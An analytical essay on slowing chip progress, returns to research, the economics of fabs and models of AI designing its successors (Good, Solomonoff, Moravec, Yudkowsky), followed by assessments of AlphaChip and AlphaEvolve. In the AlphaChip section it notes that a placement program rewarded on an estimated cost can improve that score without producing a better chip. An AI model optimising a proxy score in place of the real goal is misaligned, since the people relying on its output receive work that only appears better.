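*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) objects that the result depends on what counts as one idea. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, researchers would have become about 64,000 times more productive between 1971 and 2014, because the industry added transistors more than a million times faster with 18 times the research. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the Bloom paper, similarly calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. It questions why going from 32 million times the original density to 64 million should take no more people than the first doubling.

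Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that they were testing whether exponential growth gets harder to achieve. The objection is a fair criticism of the paper's title, but it doesn't support the expectation that k will stay constant, because a constant k requires another doubling however many ideas that takes.

Changes in researchers' talent are a more serious problem for the measurement. Dividing by wages corrects for them only if better researchers earn proportionally more. Guzey and colleagues point out that Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple in 1976, earned $25,000 that year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, when the average man with a college degree earned $20,516. If the best engineers later left chips for software, the chip industry may have replaced them with many more people of lower ability, at a much higher total cost.

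Guzey and colleagues show how far such corrections could go. They halve the eightfold estimate, assuming that half of the remaining semiconductor research had nothing to do with denser chips. Then they divide by four for lost talent and by two for companies that have grown old and bureaucratic. That leaves half as much research per doubling as in 1971. But they assumed these factors and didn't measure them, and they themselves think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for a doubling stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues made the same point in their reply, asking whether anyone believes that as many equally good researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

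A forecast of k should count the extra money each doubling takes because of lost talent and bureaucracy, along with the extra money it takes because the physical problems are harder. The cause still matters for future doublings, because a company can hire better engineers but nobody can make a physical problem easy again.

Perhaps the decline is mostly Intel's. In 2020 the blog Nintil reworked the data and found that Intel's research spending had grown 6.7-fold from 1996 to 2015, against 2.4-fold at its rival AMD, which went on to make faster progress. To separate manufacturing from design, Nintil then counted only TSMC, which makes chips for other companies, and the equipment makers. Their effective research still rose 8.1-fold from 1995 to 2015. Nintil took this as a match for the eightfold estimate in the original paper, but that rise took 43 years and this one took 20. The growth constant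 is 0.105 instead of 0.048, so r would be 3.3. (Part of the difference may be that TSMC was still a young company in 1995.)

A newer objection concerns the whole economy. Teresa Fort and colleagues found in 2025 that American companies get at least as many patents per research dollar as in the late 1970s. The magazine Asterisk concludes that companies still invent as well as before but have more trouble winning customers with better products. This might explain slow growth in crop yields, which depend on farmers buying the new seeds. It explains transistor counts poorly, because the transistors on a new chip can be counted before anyone buys it.

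### How certain is r?

The estimates for hardware range from about 2.5 to 7. Every row of the table except the last assumes that transistor counts double every two years.

| Research counted | Rise in effective research | r | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold, 1971–2014 | 5.2 | Bloom and colleagues |
| Weighted by semiconductor patents | 8-fold, 1971–2014 | 7.2 | Bloom and colleagues |
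| Broad count | 26-fold, 1971–2014 | 4.6 | Bloom and colleagues |
| Intel only | 347-fold, 1971–2014 | 2.5 | Bloom and colleagues |
| TSMC and equipment makers | 8.1-fold, 1995–2015 | 3.3 | Nintil |
| Hardware research, compared with graphics processors | 2006–2022 | 5.2 (4.3 to 7.1) | Davidson, in *GATE* |

Davidson's estimate is close to the main one, but this is weaker support than it looks, because both come from dividing the growth rate of performance by the growth rate of research. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) consider this method good enough for rough calculations but warn that it can mislead when λ is small.

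Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant k, so their output series is smooth, with no ups and downs to compare with changes in research. Anything else that grew by 7% a year would appear to have the same returns. Erdil and colleagues say that in practice a measure of research often predicts progress no better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that research has no effect. Nobody believes that about chips, but two smooth curves are weak evidence against it.

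The value of r also depends on the measure of performance. If research kept growing at 0.067, r was about 4 for energy efficiency after 2000, when k was 0.27, and close to zero for clock speeds after 2005. The published estimates also attribute the contribution of better computers to the researchers who used them. Guzey and colleagues note that a modern chip factory couldn't exist without computers, so part of the measured return to research may be a return to computing.

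*GATE* starts with an r of 5.2 but lets β vary by a factor of ten in either direction, so r could be anywhere from 0.5 to 52 at λ = 0.4. That range seems too wide for the past, since few of the estimates above fall outside 3 to 7, but it may be about right for the next few decades. If r is 5.2, research would have to grow by about 8% a year to sustain even the k of 0.40 that Epoch AI found for the price-performance of AI chips.

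### Learning by producing

Research isn't the only thing that has grown exponentially alongside chips. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. As an equation, Wright's law is

$$C = C_1 X^{-w}$$

where C is the cost of one unit, X is the number of units ever made, C₁ is the cost of the first one, and w measures how fast producers learn. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w).

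Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 how this leads to an exponential fall over time. If cumulative production grows as X = X₀e^(gt), where g is now the growth constant of production, then

$$C = C_1 X_0^{-w} e^{-wgt}$$

and cost falls at the constant rate wg. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that production and cost follow these exponentials so closely in real data that Wright's law and a generalised Moore's law perform almost equally well. (How accurate either is as a forecast is a separate matter.)

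The two laws disagree about what happens when production stops growing exponentially. Under Moore's law, cost keeps falling at the same rate because only time matters. Under Wright's law, the rate at any moment is

$$-\frac{1}{C}\frac{dC}{dt} = w\,\frac{1}{X}\frac{dX}{dt}$$

so it slows down whenever the growth of cumulative production does.

AI chips give a rough example. Epoch AI estimates that their cumulative capacity grew about 11.5-fold over 2024 and 2025, a growth constant of 1.22 a year. With a growth constant of 0.40 a year for price-performance, w is 0.40/1.22, or 0.33, so each doubling of cumulative capacity cuts the cost per unit of capacity by about 20%. If cumulative capacity grew only 20% a year, price-performance would double about every 12 years instead of every 1.7.

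Cheaper chips also let buyers get more capacity for the same money, which speeds up learning. Could this loop run on a constant budget? With budget B, capacity sold per year is B/C, so

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \frac{B}{C_1} X^{w}$$

For w below 1, X grows only as a power of time. With w = 0.33, price-performance rises roughly as the square root of t, so each doubling takes four times as long as the one before. Even with the feedback, keeping k constant requires a growing budget.

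These figures cover only two years, and w would be different if X counted chips instead of capacity. The larger problem is that sales, research and cumulative production have all grown together, partly because chip companies pay for research out of sales. Data from a period of steady growth can't separate their effects. But the disagreement may matter little in practice, because k falls when the source of progress stops growing, whether that source is research or production.

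### What a factory costs

Factories have become more expensive too. According to Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, the price of a chip factory doubles every four years (k = 0.17). TSMC's Fab 15 in Taiwan, which opened in 2012, cost about $9.3 billion. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. That is at most $27.5 billion per factory, about three times the cost of Fab 15 13 years earlier. The increase is slower than Rock's law predicts, even though building in the United States costs more. However, each Arizona factory should process far fewer wafers than Fab 15, so the cost per wafer has risen more than threefold.

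Transistors get cheaper only if the number on a wafer grows faster than the cost of making the wafer. When density doubled every two years, wafer costs could have grown at Rock's rate and still left half the gain. TSMC now advertises a 15% density increase for a new generation, so a 15% increase in wafer cost would cancel the gain.

The industry has coped partly by concentrating production. Around 2001, about two dozen companies could make the most advanced chips. Now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can, and each spreads its costs over a much larger share of the market. This consolidation has helped a great deal, but it can continue only until one company is left.

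### Did the roadmap set the pace?

Bloom and colleagues say that chip makers often treat the doubling of density as a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. From 1992 the American chip industry turned the trend into a formal roadmap, which became international in 1998. The roadmap listed what each future generation of chips would need, from lenses to chemicals, and marked the problems nobody yet knew how to solve.

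A published forecast like this can help make itself true. A new generation of chips needs printing machines, masks, chemicals and design software at about the same time, so a supplier that is ready two years early has no customers, and one that is two years late delays everyone else. A shared schedule lets each company invest on the assumption that the others will be ready. In the late 1990s chip makers moved from a new generation every three years to one every two, and later editions of the roadmap brought their dates forward, which gave competitors a reason to hurry as well.

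The target may also explain why research spending rose so steadily. If companies aim to double density every two years and spend whatever that takes, k is fixed in advance and research effort adjusts to meet it. Research then rose 18-fold because that was what keeping to the schedule required. This doesn't change the estimate of r, because the amount of research and the number of doublings it produced are the same either way.

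But transistor counts had been growing exponentially for more than twenty years before the first roadmap, so the roadmap can't have created the trend. It also couldn't sustain a rate that physics didn't allow, as the missed target of 10 gigahertz showed. Intel planned its 10-nanometre generation for about 2016 but didn't reach volume production until 2019. The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016, after the delays had begun. The schedule probably made growth steadier, and perhaps somewhat faster in the 1990s, but only while the next step was technically possible and customers were willing to pay for it.

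## What happens to the growth rate if computers design their successors?

Each doubling of chip performance has taken more research than the last, and people have done most of that research. If computers did it, every improvement in computers would also increase the capacity for research. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined the extreme case of a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

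The argument does not establish how large each improvement is or how long it takes. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the second designs one that is 5% better than itself, the third manages 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than its predecessor, but none is ever more than 22% better than the first. An explosion requires improvements that stay large enough and come quickly enough.

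### How strongly capacity feeds back

Growth in proportion to a power of capacity, which Nagy and colleagues fitted to historical records, covers these cases:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\,y^p$$

The proportional growth rate is now ky^(p−1), so k is its value when y = 1. With p = 1 this is the familiar exponential. For any other p, dividing by y^p and integrating gives

$$y = \left[\,y_0^{\,1-p} + (1-p)\,k\,t\,\right]^{1/(1-p)}$$

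If p is below 1, y grows only as a power of time. If p is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero and y becomes infinite at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{(p-1)\,k\,y_0^{\,p-1}}$$

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so it takes half as long when p = 2 and twice as long when p = 0 (linear growth).

With k = 0.35 and capacity measured in multiples of its starting level, three nearby values of p give these results:

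| Years | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 33 | 74 |
| 20 | 202 | 1,097 | about 169,000 |
| 28.6 | 1,024 | about 22,000 | infinite |

An ordinary exponential fitted to the first ten years of each curve would have a growth constant of 0.30, 0.35 or 0.43. Published constants for the performance of recent AI hardware vary more, from 0.31 to 0.48, just because researchers chose different chips. So with only a decade of data, it would be hard to distinguish the three curves, although one of them is less than 19 years from reaching infinity.

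A quantity can grow with p > 1 for a time even though it can never reach infinity, as world population did. Sandberg describes an economic model in which technology limits the number of people and each person contributes to new technology, which makes population grow at a rate proportional to its square (p = 2). In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve and put the date of infinite population at Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve matched the data well until about 1970. Then people had fewer children and growth slowed, so the predicted date was wrong. The population is now a little over eight billion.

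### Solomonoff's community of researchers

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would happen once a machine could solve problems about as well as a human computer scientist. Training the first such machine might be expensive, but its owners could copy the contents of its memory cheaply. His model has two equations:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R\,x, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = A\,c$$

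Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x is computing power per dollar. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on machine researchers. If R = 1, one year's budget at the starting price buys as many machine researchers as there are human ones. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone doubles x every four years, so A is ln 2 / 4, or 0.173.

The second equation contains the assumption that matters most. It makes the speed of progress proportional to the number of researchers, so twice as many researchers halve the doubling time. Combining the two equations gives

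$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A}{2}\left(c^2 - 1\right) + R$$

When c is large, the square dominates and growth follows the curve with p = 2. Sandberg repeats the singularity dates from Solomonoff's paper, but an exact solution of the equation gives slightly earlier ones:

| Yearly spending R | Years to the singularity, as published | Years, recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 |
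| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 |

Cutting spending to a hundredth delays the singularity by a factor of less than five, because computers keep getting cheaper while the buyers wait.

Solomonoff based his forecast on the middle row. He guessed that ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would match the computer science community, and that by about 2025 they would cost $100 million. At $10 million a year, R is 0.1. He didn't take the infinity literally, but he thought that growth by a factor of at least 100 within the 11 years was very likely.

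In his equation, most of that growth comes at the end. The community takes 5.3 years to double and another 4.5 to reach ten times its original size, but only one more year to reach a hundred times. During that year computing power per dollar has to rise a hundredfold, and by the end it doubles every two weeks. A factory needs months to process a batch of advanced chips, so something outside the equation would limit growth well before then.

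The second equation also fits the past badly. If progress were proportional to research, the 18-fold rise in chip research that Bloom and colleagues estimated would have cut the doubling time of transistor counts from two years to about six weeks.

### Moravec and Kurzweil on knowledge and speed

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that machines smarter than people would create still smarter ones, on ever shorter time scales. He gave no equations, so the roboticist Hans Moravec supplied some. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, related computer speed V to the world's knowledge W by

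$$V = e^W$$

Each new piece of knowledge then multiplies speed by the same factor. Moravec was thinking of independent improvements, such as a sorting method that needs half the steps and a circuit design that fits twice as many gates into the same space.

If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, dW/dt = 1 and V = eᵗ, which is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the work, dW/dt = V, and the solution is V = −1/t, which starts at negative t and becomes infinite at t = 0. Moravec considered a mixture the most realistic:

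$$\frac{dW}{dt} = 1 + V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{1}{e^{-t} - 1}$$

In these units, V is also the ratio of machines' contribution to research to people's, and the growth rate is (1 + V) times what people would achieve alone. The time left until the singularity is log₂(1 + 1/V) times the old doubling time. If that doubling time is two years, the singularity is about 13 years away when machines contribute 1% as much as people, seven years away when they contribute 10% as much and growth is only 10% above the human-only rate, and two years away when they contribute equally.

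Moravec called V = e^W too optimistic. New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching through a larger stock of knowledge may take more computation. He therefore tried weaker links between V and W. With V = W, growth was exponential, but with V = W² the singularity returned, which surprised him. V = W² would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge, so the assumption isn't absurd.

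Kurzweil chose V = W, apart from a constant. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote

$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

which makes knowledge and speed grow exponentially at the constant rate c₁c₂. He considered this conservative, because real innovations tend to multiply one another. But it means that computers which help to design computers don't raise the growth rate in his model at all.

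The acceleration in his model comes from the growing resources N that people devote to computing. He assumed that N grows exponentially at a rate c₄ and made the growth of knowledge proportional to N × V. The growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to e^(c₄t), so knowledge follows a double exponential. Sandberg objected that N should depend on W, since an economy with better technology can spend more on computers. Even a weak dependence, such as N growing as W^0.1, would raise the exponent p to 1.1 and give the equation a singularity.

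Kurzweil rejected p > 1 because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He also thought a double exponential matched the data. The formula he fitted to the price-performance of twentieth-century computers implies a growth constant of k = 0.77 for 2024, or a doubling every 11 months. But the price-performance of AI chips grew at about half that rate from 2023 to 2025 (k = 0.40).

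Only a small difference in assumptions separates a double exponential from a singularity. Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that any exponent p above 1 leads to a singularity, but a later one as p approaches 1. With p = 1.01 and k = 0.35, it is 286 years away. The growth rate would double only after a hundred doublings of capacity, which is more doublings than one kilogram of ordinary matter could support.

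Moravec then tried growth barely faster than proportional:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,(1 + \ln x)$$

Kurzweil proposed the same equation, on the theory that the value of a network with n users grows as n × log n. Its solution is a double exponential, which has no singularity, but squaring the logarithm makes capacity become infinite in a finite time. Adding up the doubling times shows why. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of doublings so far, the doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the first doubling time, and the total grows without bound. If the growth rate rises with the square of that number, they take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 1.64 times the first doubling time. No one could tell from real data which of the two applies, and growth would reach a physical limit long before the difference mattered.

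### When full automation makes growth accelerate

Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil in effect assumed different returns to research (r). If W is cumulative research, a constant r means V is proportional to W^r. Kurzweil's link between speed and knowledge has r = 1, and Moravec's V = W² has r = 2. With V = e^W, r rises without limit as knowledge accumulates. Solomonoff's r is infinite, because in his model a constant number of researchers can keep performance growing exponentially forever.

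Now suppose that computers do all the research, and that their speed sets how much they do each year. Then dW/dt is proportional to V, and V grows as

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \propto V^{\,2 - 1/r}$$

so p = 2 − 1/r. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1. When r is above 1, the next doubling of performance takes less than a doubling of cumulative research, while the last one has already doubled the amount of research done per year.

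The condition doesn't change if researchers duplicate one another's work. If research effort I grows in proportion to the technology level A, the growth rate in the research production function, θA^(−β)I^λ, becomes θA^(λ−β), so p = 1 + λ − β. This is above 1 when λ > β, which means r > 1. Sandberg reports the same condition in a growth model with capital, where output can become infinite even with a fixed population if the exponents of capital and existing technology in the production of new technology add up to more than 1.

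For chips, r has been about 5, far above the threshold. Taken at face value, full automation would therefore be dramatic, though how dramatic depends on λ:

| Assumption (r = 5.2, initial k = 0.35) | p | First doubling | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duplication (λ = 1) | 1.8 | 18 months | 3.5 years |
| Much duplication (λ = 0.4) | 1.3 | 21 months | about 9 years |

Both rows assume that the machines start by doing as much research as people did before and that spending on them stays constant. Even so, a ceiling would end the process early. Silicon chips have about eight doublings of energy efficiency left. With λ = 0.4, eight doublings would take between seven and eight years instead of 16.

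r could also be lower in future, but it would have to fall by about four fifths before full automation stopped accelerating growth. A more serious doubt is whether computing power is really all that the research needs.

### Ever shorter generations

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the future of AI, gave the simplest version of the argument that growth would accelerate. He imagined that chip engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design. If chip speed doubles in 18 months, the engineers then think twice as fast. The next doubling still takes them 18 months of their own time, but only nine calendar months, and the one after that takes four and a half.

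Starting from 24 months, the total time for all generations is

$$24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + \dots = \frac{24}{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}} = 48 \text{ months}$$

Infinitely many generations fit into four years because each one takes half of the time that is left. This is the discrete version of the case p = 2. Even if each generation took only 5% less time than the one before, the total would still be finite, at 40 years.

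Yudkowsky stressed that computers designing their successors is different from engineers using computers. He guessed that if someone gave Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future, the doubling time might fall from 18 months to 17. His thought experiment also has robots and sensors speeding up along with the engineers, so that nothing else slows the work. In a comment, the economist Robin Hanson replied that a loop of causes that reinforce one another need not make growth accelerate, and that the model leaves out factors that even the simplest economic growth models include.

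### A delay that machines can't shorten

Designers can't use a chip until a factory has made it. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip generation initially takes 18 months to design and always takes six months to fabricate, and that each generation doubles capacity and halves the next one's design time.

| Generation | Design (months) | Fabrication (months) | Total (months) | Finished after (months) | Finished after, if the whole generation halved (months) |
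|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 39 | 36 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 49.5 | 42 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 6 | 8.25 | 57.75 | 45 |
| Much later | almost 0 | 6 | about 6 | no limit | 48 |

The delay removes the singularity, but growth still becomes much faster than today's. In month 48, when the series without the delay has reached infinity, the factory is still working on the third generation. The length of a generation approaches six months, and growth becomes exponential again with k = 1.39, four times the original rate. Capacity doubles 14 times in ten years, a 16,000-fold increase, compared with a 32-fold increase at a constant doubling time of 24 months.

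The delay also has to be fixed. If machines shortened fabrication by 10% each generation, the fabrication times across all generations would total 60 months and the design times 36, so the model would again reach a singularity after eight years. Machines could certainly shorten some of the delay, such as the time wafers spend waiting between steps. But steps like etching and heating take time that better planning can't remove, so a minimum above zero seems very likely, even if it is well below six months.

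A small delayed part can greatly slow a whole process. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if fission had released all the neutrons immediately, but about 0.6% of them came later, from the decay of fission products. The reaction would have died out without these delayed neutrons, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived.

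Yudkowsky expects an AI to avoid such delays at first by rewriting its own software or gaining access to more existing computers. This is a good reply about how quickly an AI could become more capable, but neither method increases total computing capacity. Better software gets more out of a chip without adding to its operations per second, and more chips have to come from a factory.

### Tasks for people and scarce inputs

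Tasks that only people can do limit the growth rate in the same way as the fabrication delay. In the example above, a quarter of the original time stayed fixed, so growth could become at most four times as fast. If people keep a tenth of the work and do it no faster than before, the limit is ten times, and if they keep a hundredth, it is a hundred times. Growth might not stay that fast. When each doubling needs more research than the last, it also needs more human work, so growth slows again unless the number of people rises.

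Someone who expects acceleration can reply that the human share of the work will keep shrinking. If every generation of machines took over half of the remaining human tasks, that share would have no fixed minimum. The objection therefore holds only if some tasks stay with people permanently and every new generation requires those tasks. People might keep them because a law requires human approval or because the owners want to make certain decisions themselves.

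Physical inputs may be harder to replace. Chip research needs test wafers, time on expensive machines, and experiments with materials whose behaviour nobody can yet calculate reliably. Suppose that research effort is

$$I = C^{\alpha} E^{1-\alpha}$$

where C is the work of machines, which grows in proportion to their performance, and E is everything else, including people, laboratories and factory time. α measures how far machine work alone can increase research. If α is 0.2, doubling C while E stays the same raises research effort by only 15%.

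Growth now accelerates without limit only if

$$\alpha r > 1$$

With r = 5, α has to be above 0.2. This is more demanding than r > 1, but a process that needed machines for only a moderate part of its research could still meet it. If αr is below 1, the growth constant instead settles at

$$k = \frac{r(1-\alpha)\,g_E}{1 - \alpha r}$$

where g_E is the growth constant of the other inputs. Compared with a world in which machine work stays constant, the feedback multiplies k by 1/(1 − αr). With r = 5 this factor is 2 if α is 0.1, 4 if α is 0.15, and 10 if α is 0.18. So computers that help to design computers can raise k a great deal and still leave it constant, but close to the threshold a small error in α completely changes the forecast.

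The formula is optimistic about what the machines can do, because it assumes that enough computation can make up for any shortage of experiments. If research needed computation and experiments in fixed proportions, extra computation would become useless once experiments ran short, and k would depend only on how fast the number of experiments could grow.

Twice the computing power may also produce less than twice the thinking. Yudkowsky describes a pessimistic case in which performance rises only with the logarithm of computation, because many problems have exponentially many possible solutions to search. α would then fall towards zero as machines improved, and growth would eventually slow however high r was. Solomonoff suspected the opposite, at least for large machines, though neither he nor Yudkowsky had measurements. He thought that doubling a machine's size would more than double its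 output, because its parts can exchange all their information, while two scientists have to share ideas through language, which conveys much less.

Hanson's own economic models, as Sandberg summarises them, also end with a higher but steady growth rate. In these models, once machines can replace skilled workers, the economy can manufacture its workforce instead of waiting for children to grow up, and its doubling time falls from years to months. Hanson found a similar pattern in estimates of world output over the past two million years. Three exponential periods, for hunting, farming and industry, fitted the data better than a hyperbola, with output doubling every 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. k was roughly constant within each period and jumped more than a hundredfold between periods. Two jumps are too few to predict a third, and the estimates for early periods are very uncertain, but the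 jumps show that k can rise without a singularity following.

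## How much do machines speed up chip design today?

Engineers have used computers to design computers for more than half a century. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and a few engineers and draughtsmen laid it out by hand. One piece of silicon in a Blackwell processor has 104 billion, about 45 million times as many. Using the methods of 1971, designing it within a year would take well over 100 million people, even allowing for the fact that the 4004 team was tiny. (Repeated blocks would reduce the number a good deal, but not to anything Nvidia could hire.)

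### Help that is already in the record

Software took over this work in stages. In 1973 researchers at Berkeley released SPICE, a program that predicts how a circuit will behave before anyone builds it. In 1983 three IBM researchers published simulated annealing and used it to place components on chips. The method moves components at random, accepting some moves that make the layout worse at first and fewer as it runs. Later in the 1980s, engineers began to write code describing what a circuit should do and let software work out the logic gates. Each generation of these programs ran on computers that the previous generation had helped to design.

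Computers have therefore long helped to design computers, and the measured k already includes this feedback. Chips became harder to design at the same time, which kept growth from taking off. In the late 1990s, the American industry consortium Sematech estimated that the number of transistors per chip grew by 58% a year (k = 0.46), while the number that one designer could handle grew by 21% (k = 0.19). The human work per chip therefore grew at the difference, 0.27, doubling every 2.6 years. Companies coped by hiring more designers and reusing blocks from earlier designs.

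Better design tools therefore help keep k where it is. For k to rise, machines would have to take over human work faster than new chips create it, or keep finding improvements that engineers would have missed. A one-time saving would not raise k. If AI shortened every chip project by a year, each later chip would arrive a year earlier. With k = 0.40, a dollar would then buy 49% more performance at any given date than without AI, but k would still be 0.40.

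### From specification to delivery

Companies rarely publish complete schedules, so the durations below are rough. They are typical of a large new AI processor, and a small change to an existing chip takes much less time than a new architecture.

| Step | Months | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and architecture | 6 | Simulating and comparing designs |
| Circuit design and verification | 14 | Most of the work |
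| Physical design (placing and wiring the circuits) | 6 | Most of the work |
| Making masks and processing wafers | 4 | Mask calculations, waiting times |
| Packaging | 2 | Very little |
| Testing the first chips and correcting errors | 4 | Finding the causes of errors |
| Total | 36 | |

The first three steps take 26 months and are done almost entirely on computers. If AI halved that time, the project would take 23 months instead of 36. If AI made those steps instantaneous, the project would still take ten months, a fixed delay like the fabrication delay in the previous section.

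AI could save more time by catching more design errors in simulation than by speeding up any single factory step. If the first chips contain a serious error, the company often has to order new masks and wait several months for another batch. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects went into production with their first version.

But shorter design projects don't necessarily bring new generations sooner. Nvidia already releases AI chips about once a year, because its teams start on the next chip long before the last one ships. A new manufacturing process arrives only every two or three years, and faster designers would still have to wait for it. Building a factory can take even longer. TSMC's first Arizona factory took three and a half years from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in late 2024. AI can help plan such a project,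 but the concrete still has to dry and engineers have to install and adjust the machines.

### The dispute over Google's chip placement

The best-known claim that AI designs chips better than people concerns physical design. A chip contains large ready-made blocks, called macros, and up to millions of much smaller cells. Where the macros are placed affects how long the wires are, which in turn affects the chip's speed and power use. In June 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a program could place the macros in under six hours, with results at least as good as those of human experts on all key measures.

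The program uses reinforcement learning, which means that it learns by trial and error from rewards. It puts the macros on a grid one at a time and receives a reward only after the last one. The reward is the negative of an estimated cost,

$$\text{cost} = W + 0.5\,D + 0.5\,G$$

where W measures wire length, D how densely the parts are packed and G how congested the wiring is. (The weights are those Google's engineers later recommended.) *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises the method for learning little from each attempt, and the late reward is one reason.

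*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) tested the method independently and found that simulated annealing, then forty years old, usually did better. A 2022 study inside Google had reached the same conclusion.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the testers hadn't run the method as described in *Nature*. According to the reply, the testers had skipped the pre-training, in which the program practises on other chips, which removed its ability to learn from experience. They had also used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped the training too early, and chosen test chips that didn't resemble modern ones.

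These were reasonable objections, and Cheng and colleagues reran the tests to answer them. They used Google's own pre-trained model, now called AlphaChip, and added designs for a 7-nanometre process. They ran 256 data-collecting processes instead of 26 and trained for up to twice as long as Google suggested. They also improved the annealing program. Across nine combinations of chip and manufacturing process, annealing achieved the best estimated layout quality in six and AlphaChip in three. AlphaChip did better than annealing on one measure of timing in six of the nine. A commercial tool from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight.

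The results for a four-core processor, one of the larger designs, show how widely the methods differ in how much computing they use. In the processor-hours, an hour on a graphics processor counts as ten hours on an ordinary one.

| Method | Running time | Processor-hours | Total wire length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 64 hours | 21,507 | 33.2 metres |
| Simulated annealing | 11 hours | 896 | 28.9 metres |
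| Cadence's commercial tool | 20 minutes | 2.6 | 23.1 metres |
| Human experts | under 12 hours | | 25.9 metres |

The testers seem to have run AlphaChip properly. On the one test chip that Google has published, they reached an estimated cost of 0.761 (lower is better), compared with 0.787 in Google's own reference run. Annealing did better still, at 0.750. The testers also found that the estimated cost is a poor guide to the finished chip. Among good placements, its rank correlation was 0.40 with final wire length and below 0.1 with timing, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A program rewarded for lowering the estimated cost can therefore get much better at it without designing a much better chip.

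Google's strongest evidence for AlphaChip is its own use of it. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip placed more blocks with each of three generations of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and that its layouts had shorter wires than those of the company's engineers. But Google pre-trained the public model on 20 TPU blocks that outsiders don't have, so they can't check whether the method works better on those blocks. AlphaChip's layouts are evidently good enough to manufacture, but the independent tests give no reason to believe that it speeds up design compared with the tools engineers already had.

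### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a later system that can work on many more kinds of problem. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices. After the new circuit passed checks that it still worked correctly, Google included it in an upcoming TPU. The company gave no figure for how much the change improved the chip.

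In software, AlphaEvolve made one important kernel, a small program that multiplies large matrices, 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. If 23% faster means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could save. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. These savings are valuable to a company of Google's size, but at their recent growth rate (k = 0.92), AI chip sales grow by 1% in about four days and by 0.7% in less than three.

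The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. In May, Google DeepMind (2026) added that it regularly used AlphaEvolve in designing the next TPUs, and that the system had found better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory in two days instead of months. These are all the company's own claims, and speeding up a task shortens the whole project only if other work was waiting for it.

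### Agents that write and check circuits

AlphaEvolve needs a reliable automatic score, which is hard to get for a whole chip. Engineers check a design by simulating it with a testbench, a program that supplies inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. They judge their progress by coverage, which *LLM4Cov* (2026) describes as a measure of how thoroughly the tests have exercised the design. Full coverage doesn't prove that the chip is correct, because a test may run a faulty part without checking the output that would reveal the fault.

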